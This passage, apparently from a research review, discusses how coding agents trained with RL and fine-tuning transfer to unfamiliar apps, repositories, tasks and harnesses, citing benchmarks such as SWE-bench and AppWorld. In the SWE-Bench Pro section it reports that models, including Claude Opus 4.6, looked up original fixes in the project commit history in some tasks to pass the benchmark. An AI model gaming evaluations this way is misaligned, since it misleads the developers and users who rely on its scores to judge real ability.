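These baselines make an earlier result easier to interpret. Fang and colleagues' GRPO-trained 9B model scored almost 10 points lower on the challenge set than on the normal set. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the untrained 9B model already had a gap of 7 points, and GRPO widened it to 12. Most of the benefit of training still carried over to tasks with unfamiliar apps. The 9B model gained about 90% as much on the challenge set as on the normal set, and the 35B model gained slightly more on the challenge set.

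Transfer here is far better than between Xi and colleagues' environments. AppWorld's apps share a programming language, a documentation system and a harness, and a challenge task can combine a new app with familiar ones, so the agent can reuse much of its routine for looking up a call, running it and reading the result. The models are also newer. These results suggest that an agent trained on several well-documented APIs can learn another in the same style, but they don't predict how it would fare with an undocumented API that follows different conventions.

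SFT gains carried over less well. The 35B model gained 12.5 points on the normal set but only 3.8 on the challenge set, and the 4B model's challenge score fell slightly. The weaker transfer may be due to the particular training trajectories as much as to SFT itself. The comparison in *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes ESAT, a system that fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on synthetic trajectories and reached 75.2% and 58.5% on the two sets.

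Ma and colleagues also tested an alternative to GRPO's equal credit for every action in an attempt. ProCredit reruns the task's automatic checks after each turn and rewards the change in the share that pass. If Φ_t is that share after turn t, the extra reward is

$$r_t=0.5\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1})$$

An agent that disables one of two alarms now gets a higher reward than one that disables neither, even though both fail the task. On the challenge set, this change raised the 4B model's score from 46.5% to 53.0% but the 35B model's only from 66.7% to 68.1%. Training may also affect how a model reacts to errors. Before training, the 4B model's next words became more varied after an error message. GRPO roughly halved this increase, while ProCredit preserved it. More variety could help an agent try another approach, though the researchers didn't measure whether it helped the model recover more often.

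### When RL widens the range of solved tasks

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld with RL and found the opposite of exploration collapse. On the challenge set, the average success rate rose from 19.7% to 66.1%, and the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts rose from 37.7% to 82.5%. On the normal set, the share solved at least once in four attempts rose from 58.9% to 93.5%. The untrained and trained models had the same limits of 100 turns and about 61,000 tokens.

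One reason may be the number of attempts per task during training, since GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both is

$$P=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a hard task on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Pu and colleagues used 32. Cutting this to 8 lowered the normal-set score by 16.4 points, although that version also had less training data overall. They also added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Without it, the model's choices became much less varied after about 70 training steps, and its score on the development set stopped improving. Each comparison used only one training run per variant.

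Turn and token limits had a larger effect in unfamiliar apps. Pu and colleagues trained the model with limits of 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens. Raising these to 100 turns and 61,000 tokens at test time added 3.7 points on the normal set and 11.5 on the challenge set. An agent using a new API may need extra turns to read documentation and correct its first mistakes, so a limit chosen for the training apps can understate how well the agent transfers.

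## Repository-editing agents on unfamiliar code and tasks

A coding agent's new job can differ from its training in the repository, the build and test setup, the programming language or the kind of task. The `src` folder and Django's `runtests.py` script, described earlier, are differences in setup. The task changes when, for example, an agent trained to fix reported bugs has to write tests, finish a half-written function or build a library. An agent may cope with one kind of change and fail at another, so a developer needs to know which ones an evaluation includes.

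### Where SWE-bench Verified gets its issues

SWE-bench Verified, the usual benchmark, keeps the language and the kind of task fixed. Each of its 500 tasks consists of a real issue from a Python project and a snapshot of the code from before the fix. The agent edits the code, and the grader runs tests the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and should now pass, while others already passed and should still pass.

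The 500 tasks come from only 12 repositories. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, count 231 from Django (46%), 75 from the algebra library SymPy and 44 from the documentation tool Sphinx, so these three projects supply 70% of the tasks. Django makes up a smaller share of the full SWE-bench, from which people selected the 500. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports that 850 of its 2,294 tasks, or 37%, come from Django.

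An agent that solves 80% of the Django tasks and 40% of those in each other repository would score 58% overall, but only 43% if each repository had equal weight. For a developer who wants to use the agent on a project outside the benchmark's twelve repositories, 43% is the better guide.

Django's code, issues and fixes are public, so a model may have seen them before it is trained as an agent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a Django task whose hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. An agent that recalls this can pass, while an equally skilled agent that has only the issue and the old code will probably fail.

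To find out how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix to a Django login function after seeing part of one sentence from the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from a fix to the Astropy project word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

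OpenAI also asked engineers to review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark), mostly tests that require details missing from the issue. If none of the 82 could be solved without prior knowledge of the tests or solutions, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. Yet Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. A strong model can sometimes guess the function name that a test requires, but memorization probably explains part of the score.

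OpenAI concluded that higher scores on *SWE-bench Verified* no longer reflect meaningful progress in real software development, and it stopped reporting them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page for it. These judgements mainly concern frontier models. The benchmark can still be useful for comparing a small model before and after training, because whatever the untrained model remembers about Django helps both scores. This comparison doesn't work if the training itself adds knowledge of the benchmark's repositories.

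### Seven issue-fixing models on other Django work

Researchers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, tested whether training on issues helps with other work in the same repository. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, chose Django because it dominates SWE-bench Verified. If training on issues improves coding in general, the gain should show up there. They took one version of Django and built three tasks from the same 359 methods (functions that belong to a class):

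- generation, where the model gets a description of a method and writes its body
- completion, where it gets the first half of a method and writes the rest
- repair, where it gets a file with one broken method and the resulting error messages, and has to find and fix the method

The researchers graded the answers with Django's own tests. They also used 341 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles. Each model had one attempt per problem and no harness, so it received the relevant file in its prompt and replied with code.

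The table covers seven publicly released models that their developers trained on issue-fixing trajectories. It gives the change in percentage points from each model before that training. The SWE-bench Verified figures come from the developers' own reports.

| Trained model | Untrained version | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
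| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

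All seven models improved greatly at fixing issues, but 18 of their 28 other scores fell. Repair scores fell for six models, which is surprising because repair is the task most like fixing an issue. Generation scores rose slightly for six models.

The evidence that training brought no general gain is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Many of the changes are small. A 2.5-point difference on a Django task amounts to nine methods, each attempted once. Two models, OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B, account for about 87% of the net loss on the Django tasks, and both sometimes ignored the requested output format. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in agent-style tags that the grader couldn't parse. The other five models lost an average of only 1.6 points on the Django tasks. But 53% of all the answers that went from right to wrong after training had mistakes in the code itself.

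DeepSWE-Preview was the only model with more gains than losses. Its developers trained it with RL, which may have helped, since in the OpenAgent tests RL preserved more of a model's ability to follow new tool descriptions than SFT did. But it also started from a newer model than the other six did, so the cause is uncertain.

The researchers then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models on one Django task at a time, using 3,180 methods from classes unrelated to those in the test. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5.3 to 23.1 points, but 13 of 18 scores on the other tests fell. The 32B model trained on completion gained 14.5 points on completion and lost 22.8 on repair. Training on the same repository therefore did not make up for a change of task, even when both tasks involved writing short methods.

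### Taking away the harness is also a shift

The seven models had mostly practised searching a repository, opening files and editing them through tools. In the Django tests, they received the right file and had to give a plain answer. This removed the searching, where training might have helped most, and changed the output format. A poor score could therefore reflect the missing harness as much as narrow coding skill.

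Shibaev and colleagues checked this on method generation by running four models in SWE-agent, the harness that matches two of them. The agent now had to open the file itself. The table shows the percentage of methods each model wrote correctly.

| Model | No harness | Harness, 10 steps | Harness, 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (untrained) | 52.9 | 0.0 | not tested |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9 | 24.5 | not tested |
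| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (untrained) | 64.1 | 8.6 | not tested |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6 | 39.6 | 63.5 |

The trained 32B model needed 75 steps in the harness to match what the untrained model did without one. This is a good reason not to use an agent for a small job when the relevant file is already known. But with ten steps in the harness, the trained models beat the untrained ones by 24.5 and 31.0 points on a task outside their training, which suggests that their training transferred.

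The untrained 32B model's score with 75 steps is missing. A score also close to 64% would mean that training had mainly taught the model to finish sooner, while a score near 9% would mean that training had taught something that carries over to at least one new task in the same harness. Because trained agents often depend on their harness, a test of a new task should keep the harness fixed. It should also give both the trained and untrained models enough steps to finish.

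### Public and private repositories

A company's private code is a more demanding test of how agents handle unfamiliar repositories, because a model is unlikely to have read it. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a benchmark with 731 tasks from public repositories and 276 from the private code of 18 startups. The public projects use licences such as the GPL, which discourage companies from training on the code. Solutions are long, averaging 107 changed lines across four files.

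In Scale's first runs in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on public tasks to 17.8% on private ones, and GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. The table gives newer scores from Morph's September 2026 copy of Scale's results. It includes only the four models tested with the same harness, mini-swe-agent, on both sets.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 |
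| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | −15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 |

The margins of error are about 3 to 4 points for the public scores and 6 for the private ones. Claude's drop could therefore be due to chance, but GPT-5.4's almost certainly isn't. GPT-5.4 went from second place in this group to last, so a company that chose a model by its public score could end up with one that does worse than the alternatives on its own code.

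Comparing runs that used different harnesses or budgets can exaggerate the gap between public and private scores. Scale now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on public tasks, based on a newer run. Comparing that with its old private score of 14.9% would suggest a gap of 27 points, but the gap in the original runs was 8 points.

Even with a fixed harness, unfamiliar code may not be the only reason agents score lower on the private tasks, which may also be harder. Public scores may also be too high, because the containers for SWE-bench Pro included each project's full commit history, where an agent could look up the original fix. Morph cites a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 21% of 100 tasks with mini-swe-agent. The harness's maintainers closed the report in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial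 Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied fixes this way.

Faulty grading also makes these results less certain. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that advice after an audit of the public set, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. The audit didn't cover the private tasks, so differences in grading could account for part of the gap. In September 2026, Scale released a checked public set of 642 tasks, which should make future comparisons more reliable.

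### Programming languages

There is less evidence about programming languages, and it is older. In Scale's 2025 runs, some models solved more than 30% of Go and Python tasks, while JavaScript and TypeScript results ranged from almost 0% to over 30% across models. Results varied at least as much between repositories. In some, no model solved more than 10% of the tasks, while in others certain models solved over half. A low JavaScript score may therefore come from a few difficult projects.

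A better test would follow Tran and colleagues, who kept a phone task fixed and changed only the app. A developer could choose libraries that exist in two languages and ask for the same new feature in both. Training tasks in other languages exist. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a collection, SWE-rebench V2, in which only 7,200 of the 32,700 tasks are in Python. However, the training studies discussed below use almost entirely Python code, so it is unknown whether their gains would carry over to another language.

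### Hybrid-Gym: practising the shared parts of coding tasks

One remedy for narrow training is to train agents on skills that many coding tasks require. In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such skills in successful trajectories from fixing issues, writing tests and building libraries. They used a language model to classify every action as reasoning, exploring the repository, running existing code, writing the solution or checking it. Reasoning, exploring and writing made up about 70% of the actions, and exploring was the most common category in all three kinds of work.

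None of those three activities requires a working installation of the project, which is usually the expensive part of building a training environment. The researchers therefore designed four tasks that mostly avoid it:

- Function localisation: find a function from a short description, among an average of 2,925 in the repository, and add a comment to it.
- Issue localisation: find the code responsible for an issue and leave a comment with a plan for the fix.
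- Dependency search: find everything that a given function calls directly and add comments there.
- Function generation: rewrite a function whose body has been deleted. The tests run in a separate script that needs about two packages, compared with 26 for a whole repository.

They collected 4,470 successful trajectories from stronger models, covering 762 repositories, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved after training on different datasets. The benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified for fixing issues, SWT-Bench Verified for writing tests, and Commit-0 Lite for building libraries.

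| Training data | Fixing issues | Writing tests | Building libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Gym (issues only) | 20.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| R2E-Gym (issues only) | 34.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| SWE-smith (issues only) | 40.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Play (all three kinds of work) | 31.2 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| Hybrid-Gym and SWE-Play | 33.6 | 21.0 | 15.5 |

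These models had tools, so the results help answer the question that the Django study left open. Training only on issues improved library building for all three datasets but lowered test-writing scores for two of them. Part of that drop may come from the harness, since the datasets' developers didn't all use the same one. Hybrid-Gym raised all three scores without including any of the three jobs in training, and did about as well as SWE-Play, which included them all. Combining the two worked better than either alone, so training on other tasks did not replace training on the jobs themselves.

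Much of the improvement may come from basic competence with tools. Training reduced the share of attempts in which the model got stuck repeating an action from 29% to 2%, and raised the share in which it edited the correct file from 46% to 75%. A stronger model would already avoid most of these problems, so it might gain less.

Smaller experiments on 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks suggest what makes a practice task useful. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model gave its plan in a message instead of a code comment. Programming puzzles placed in a dummy repository helped little, probably because they involve no searching. Trajectories from o3-mini often put the reasoning in one turn and the tool call in the next, and a model trained on them stopped calling tools. The same trajectories worked well after the researchers merged those turns.

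### More repositories or more trajectories from each?

Xie and colleagues also made the most direct comparison, keeping the total at 500 trajectories. A model did better when each trajectory came from a different repository than when all 500 came from seven repositories. Using the 12 repositories from SWE-bench brought no advantage. These results favour variety, but the test had only 50 tasks, so each task shifts the score by two percentage points.

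Large collections from 2026 give similar results but don't isolate the cause. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one procedure to train the same Qwen3 model on three datasets. It scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified with data from SWE-Gym's 11 repositories, 54.6% with SWE-smith's 128 and 64.0% with their own Scale-SWE, which covers 5,200. SWE-smith has about 12 times as many repositories as SWE-Gym and 20 times as many tasks, yet it gave no better result. Its bugs are artificial and mostly logic errors, while SWE-Gym's come from real projects. More repositories may therefore help little if they all supply the same kind of problem. Scale-SWE's higher score could also be due to its size, because the researchers didn't match the amount of training data.

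Fu and colleagues compared OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 environments from 12,800 repositories (fewer than four per repository), with the older SWE-rebench, which had 18,800 usable environments from 3,300 repositories. Using the SWE-agent harness, a 32B model scored 62.4% after training on OpenSWE and 50.2% after training on SWE-rebench. A 72B model scored 66.0% and 63.4%, respectively. Mixing the two collections raised the 72B model's score to 68.0% but lowered the 32B model's to 61.4%, so extra variety may help larger models more.

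Scores in that study kept rising roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, but a longer run contains more training of every kind, so the curve doesn't show what more repositories alone would add. Zhao and colleagues removed every repository that appears in SWE-bench Verified from their training data, whereas Fu and colleagues describe removing only the benchmark's tasks, so other Django tasks may remain in theirs.

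No one has yet run an experiment that fixes the number of trajectories, for example at 10,000, and draws them from 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 repositories with the same mix of bugs. Until someone does, a developer who wants an agent for unfamiliar projects can reasonably add new repositories before adding more trajectories from repositories already in the training data.

### SERA: adapting to one codebase

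A company whose agent will work in only one repository may not need variety. Shen and colleagues argue that it should train on that repository, and their method, SERA, makes this possible without any tests. A teacher model starts from a randomly chosen function, receives a vague instruction about a possible bug and makes some change. It then writes a description of the change and tries to reproduce it from the description alone. Software compares the two sets of edits. If P₁ is the set of changed lines in the first attempt and P₂ the set in the second, the overlap is

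$$r=\frac{|P_1\cap P_2|}{|P_1|}$$

If the first attempt changed ten lines and the second reproduced six of them, r is 0.6. For training on a single repository, the researchers kept second attempts with r of at least 0.5. They combined 3,000 of these with 5,000 first attempts, at a cost of about $1,300 per repository.

After this training, a Qwen3-32B model solved 52.2% of the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.2% for its much larger teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. It scored 51.1% on SymPy, where the teacher scored 48.9%, and 37.1% on Sphinx, where the teacher scored 43.5%. Its leads on Django and SymPy are within the normal variation between runs, so it is about as good as the teacher on those two. When the researchers mixed Django trajectories with general ones from other repositories, results improved as the share of Django data increased. Training on Django data alone was enough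 to match the teacher at 8,000 trajectories, while training on general data alone was still not enough at 16,000.

This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, who saw no benefit from using the test's own repositories. But they had only 500 trajectories across 12 repositories, in which the agent practised finding functions, while SERA used thousands from one repository, in which the agent practised making whole changes. The Django study also suggests that knowledge of a repository may not help when the task is different.

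SERA's results come from public repositories, although it is meant mainly for private code. The base model had probably already been trained on Django's code, so an unknown codebase might offer more to learn or be harder to learn from. The test may also overstate the agent's ability. The training data came from five snapshots from across the test period, and a later snapshot can contain the fix for an earlier issue. That fix could have appeared in the training data even though no trajectory mentioned the issue. A company can avoid this by training on snapshots up to a certain date and testing on issues fixed afterwards.

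The study also doesn't report how each specialised model did in the other two repositories. A company with several codebases would need those results to decide between one general agent and several specialised ones.

### Uneven results in stronger models

Stronger models have uneven skills too. Shibaev and colleagues also gave their three Django tasks to eight commercial models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly level on generation (84.7% and 86.4%) and completion (78.0% and 78.3%), but GPT-5 repaired 79.7% of the broken methods and Gemini 3 Pro only 61.0%, a gap that would not show up in a comparison on the first two tasks alone.

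In Scale's 2025 runs, the best models had steadier results across repositories and languages than smaller ones, so some of this unevenness may shrink as models improve. Benchmarks with very high scores are a poor way to check this. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.0% on SWE-bench Pro. If that score covers the original public tasks and about 30% of them are broken, at least 23 of the 93 points come from broken tasks. Many of the tasks it failed may also be broken, so the score is of little use for finding the agent's weaknesses.

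## Training coding agents for more than one harness

In the Django tests, the trained models were taken out of their training harness and given a new task at the same time. A harness can also change while the task stays the same. For example, a company may take a model trained in one coding tool and run it in Claude Code, OpenHands or its own harness. The repository, the issue and the hidden tests don't change, but the agent has to use different tools, read a history arranged differently and perhaps decide for itself when to stop.

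### Habits a model can learn from its harness

The KwaiKAT Team at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, describes three ways to overfit to a harness in its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). These invented examples show what each might look like:

- Action format: An agent learned to edit files with a structured function call that contains a path and the new text. Its next harness expects a shell command inside a block of text. The agent keeps sending function calls, which the harness can't read.
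- History layout: In training, the agent could look back at the full output of every test. Its next harness replaces older steps with a summary that omits the failing line number. The agent guesses the line instead of running the test again.
- Control flow: The training harness always told the agent to review its work before submitting. The next harness gives no such reminder, so the agent submits its first patch untested.

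None of these habits reduces the agent's reward while the harness stays the same, so ordinary training doesn't discourage them. Tests based on renaming, such as PIPE, can detect part of the first problem but not the other two.

### How much results vary between harnesses

Some harnesses may work better than others, so a lower score in a new harness doesn't prove that the training was too narrow. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) measured the difference between harnesses with two off-the-shelf models. They ran each model in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 command-line tasks, 300 attempts in total. The instructions were nearly identical, and each attempt had a 15-minute limit.

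| Harness | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Even the largest gap is borderline, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. Token use differed by a factor of about 40, and the harnesses ranked in the same order for both models. The two models come from different companies, so the harnesses probably explain this pattern more than either company's training does.

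The factor of 40 may be exaggerated, though. Goose's figures come to about 13,000 or 14,000 tokens per attempt, or fewer than 800 per turn. Coding harnesses normally resend the instructions and history at every turn, which should take more than 800 tokens, so the figures may cover only part of Goose's use. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. They counted tokens the same way for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose totals differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

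The harnesses also led to different kinds of failure. By the study's classification, 14 of the 100 attempts in OpenHands-SDK ended with the agent accepting a wrong solution, while none did in the other two harnesses. A developer who moves a trained agent to OpenHands-SDK without also testing the untrained model there could mistake such failures for a result of the training.

Training in one harness can produce much larger gaps. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned one model on trajectories from mini-swe-agent and another on trajectories from OpenHands, then tested both models in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, the models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of the tasks in the harness they had trained in and 19.0% to 28.0% in the other, according to the summary in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Harness quality can't explain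 this gap, because each harness gave good results with the model trained in it and poor results with the other model.

### Four training harnesses and a new one

An obvious remedy is to train in several harnesses. Le and colleagues tested how much this helps Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned the model on successful trajectories from four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They then trained it with GRPO on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks, from the same four harnesses. They used a fifth, minimal harness called weak-ReAct only for testing. All tests used SWE-bench Verified.

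A developer with several harnesses has to choose which attempts GRPO compares. Let r be the reward, 1 or 0, for attempt i at task x in harness h. The researchers compared two rules:

$$A^{\text{Within}}_{x,h,i}=\frac{r_{x,h,i}-\mu_{x,h}}{\sigma_{x,h}+\varepsilon},\qquad A^{\text{Cross}}_{x,h,i}=\frac{r_{x,h,i}-\mu_{x}}{\sigma_{x}+\varepsilon}$$

"Within" uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of attempts at the task in the same harness. "Cross" uses the mean and standard deviation of attempts at the task across all four harnesses. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

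Suppose an agent attempts a task four times in OpenHands and succeeds every time, then fails all four attempts in Aider. Under Within, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the rewards. Under Cross, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each OpenHands attempt has an advantage of about +1 and each Aider attempt about −1. The agent can now learn from the difference in results, but the harness may have caused part of that difference. Cross discourages everything the agent did in Aider, including any sensible steps that failed only because of Aider's tools.

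This was common under Within, where 55% of the recorded attempts had an advantage of zero. Under Cross, none could, because the researchers had kept only tasks with both successes and failures across the four harnesses.

The table shows the change from the fine-tuned model in percentage points. The training-harness results are averages over two attempts per task in each harness, and the new-harness results are averages over eight.

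| Test | Rule | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four training harnesses | Within | +0.48 | not given |
| Four training harnesses | Cross | +0.77 | +0.03 to +1.52 |
| New harness | Within | −0.03 | −0.64 to +0.59 |
| New harness | Cross | +0.13 | −0.65 to +0.92 |

Once corrected for the number of comparisons, even the interval for Cross in the training harnesses includes zero (−0.21 to +1.75). The choice of rule made no clear difference in the new harness either. Cross led Within by an average of 0.16 points over three training runs of each version (interval −0.41 to +0.72).

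The harness affected the success rate far more than the training did. Across the six versions of the model tested, the success rate averaged 2.1% in Aider and 9.3% in OpenHands, while the best and worst versions differed by only 0.9 points on average. The agent's mix of actions, such as searching, editing and testing, also depended mainly on the harness. By a standard measure of difference between distributions, the smallest gap between two harnesses was at least 59 times the largest gap between the fine-tuned model and the Cross model in the same harness.

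These results leave open whether training in several harnesses works. The main limitation is that the study has no model trained in a single harness for comparison, so it can't show whether four harnesses were better than one. The training also barely improved the model even in familiar harnesses, so there was little improvement to transfer. The model solved only about 6% of tasks on average, and a stronger one might respond differently. It also learned from a fixed set of old attempts, although collecting new ones halfway through made no clear difference.

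Some apparent dependence on a harness may also come from software errors. When Le and colleagues ran another model, Seed-Coder-8B, in OpenHands and Qwen Code, all 1,000 attempts in each ended in a harness error without producing a patch. They left these results out of the comparison, which is sensible because a score of zero would have suggested that the model lacked skill.

### Eighteen harnesses made from interchangeable parts

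Bai, Song and colleagues did include the single-harness comparison in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and their results are much more encouraging. They divided a harness into five parts: system prompt, tools, reply format, history handling and workflow. They wrote three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses.

Training in all 243 harnesses would take a lot of compute, so the researchers chose a subset in which every pair of versions from two different parts appears equally often. Two parts with three versions each have nine possible pairs, so the subset's size must be a multiple of nine. By a theorem from experimental design, five such parts need at least 11 harnesses. The researchers therefore used 18, the smallest multiple of nine above that minimum, and every pair appears twice. During training, the agent attempted each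 task in two harnesses that were as similar as possible, and different tasks used different harnesses from the subset.

They trained two Qwen3 models in this way and compared them with models trained in one fixed harness for the same number of steps. The tasks involved files in a workspace, such as office work, research and coding. One test used 18 other combinations of the same parts. Another used Claude Code, which they hadn't built or used in training. The table gives GRPO results, averaged over three benchmarks.

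| Model and test | Untrained | One harness | 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, new combinations | 19.3% | 31.1% | 40.9% |
| 4B, Claude Code | 24.5% | 28.6% | 37.2% |
| 30B, new combinations | 30.8% | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| 30B, Claude Code | 32.0% | 35.4% | 41.2% |

Training in 18 harnesses instead of one added 5 to 10 points in these tests, and 2.5 to 6.3 points with PPO, the older RL algorithm. The Claude Code results are the better evidence, because the other test harnesses were new combinations of parts that had all appeared in training. In Claude Code, the 4B model gained about 4 points over the untrained model when trained with GRPO in one harness, and almost 13 when trained in 18. On the hardest of the three benchmarks, training in one harness lowered its Claude Code score from 6.8% to 5.8%.

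The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute their results to any one cause. Bai and colleagues used fresh attempts throughout training, more harnesses, different tasks and models that succeeded more often. Their study is still the better guide to whether variety helps, because only it directly compares one harness with many. But its results may not fully carry over to repairing large repositories, which was not its main subject.

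### Simple harnesses or real products

Developers disagree about which harnesses to train in. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, argues against relying on finished harness products. Their safeguards and many instructions steer the model, and their parts depend on one another, so a developer can't change how the agent handles history without changing other parts. The MiMo developers instead started with a minimal loop and recombined simple prompts, tools and ways of handling history.

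The KwaiKAT Team trained its model both in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that keeps the full history and has few tools, and in products including Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. The simple harness gives a clear record of how the agent solved a task, while the products resemble the conditions in which customers will use the agent. The team also rewrote tool names, argument formats, replies and prompts in its training data, and added faults such as missing packages and cut-off output.

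Training in finished products creates two technical problems. First, a product may shorten the history or hand part of the work to a second agent, which splits one attempt into several records with different beginnings. GRPO then has no obvious group of attempts to compare, so the team used PPO. Second, products exchange text with the model, and converting that text back into tokens doesn't always reproduce the tokens that the model generated. Training can then adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never generated. This mismatch occurred in about 40% of samples from tasks with around 200 turns, and the team solved it by recording the original tokens.

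KAT-Coder-V2.5 scored 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro, second to Claude Opus 4.8 among the five models compared. But the test ran in Claude Code, one of the harnesses used to train KAT-Coder-V2.5, so the score doesn't measure how well the model handles an unfamiliar harness.

Training on a fixed mixture of harnesses may also miss some of the benefit of using several. *Harness-S* (2026) describes a method that collects successes from modified versions of a harness when the agent fails in the original, then teaches the agent to succeed in the original. A Qwen3.5-4B model trained this way did better in Claude Code and OpenClaw than one trained with GRPO on a fixed mixture of harnesses, but it still did worse in both than in its original harness.

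### Shipping the model with its harness

Whether a developer needs to train a model in several harnesses depends on who will choose the harness it runs in. A company that releases a model for others to use can't control that choice, so it has good reason to train in many. If it knows which harnesses its customers prefer, it should include those. Le and colleagues cite OpenForgeRL, where a model trained only in a harness called ZeroClaw gained 4.6 points in Codex, while a model trained in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex gained 20.3.

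A company that sells a complete coding agent can instead train the model and harness together. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, starting with mini-swe-agent as the harness. Periodically, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the agent's recent trajectories, looked for recurring problems and wrote new tools or hooks (small programs that send the agent a message when a particular event occurs). The agent then attempted the same tasks with and without each proposed change.

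The researchers measured the share of attempts that succeeded and the share that GRPO could learn from, which must come from groups with mixed results. They kept a change only if it raised at least one of these rates and lowered neither. In one case, the agent ran fewer tests as training continued, despite having a testing tool and reminders to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the patch-preparation tool to run related tests automatically and added a hook that reported failures. Both rates rose, so the change stayed.

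During training, the agent also received short written advice about individual tasks, which the researchers removed for testing. To separate the effect of the harness from that of the advice, they trained another model with the same kind of advice in the plain harness and tested both models in both harnesses.

| Trained in | Tested in | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
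|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness | Plain harness | 52.2% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Plain harness | Final harness | 54.2% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| Evolving harness | Plain harness | 52.8% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| Evolving harness | Final harness | 57.6% | 37.3% | 39.7% |

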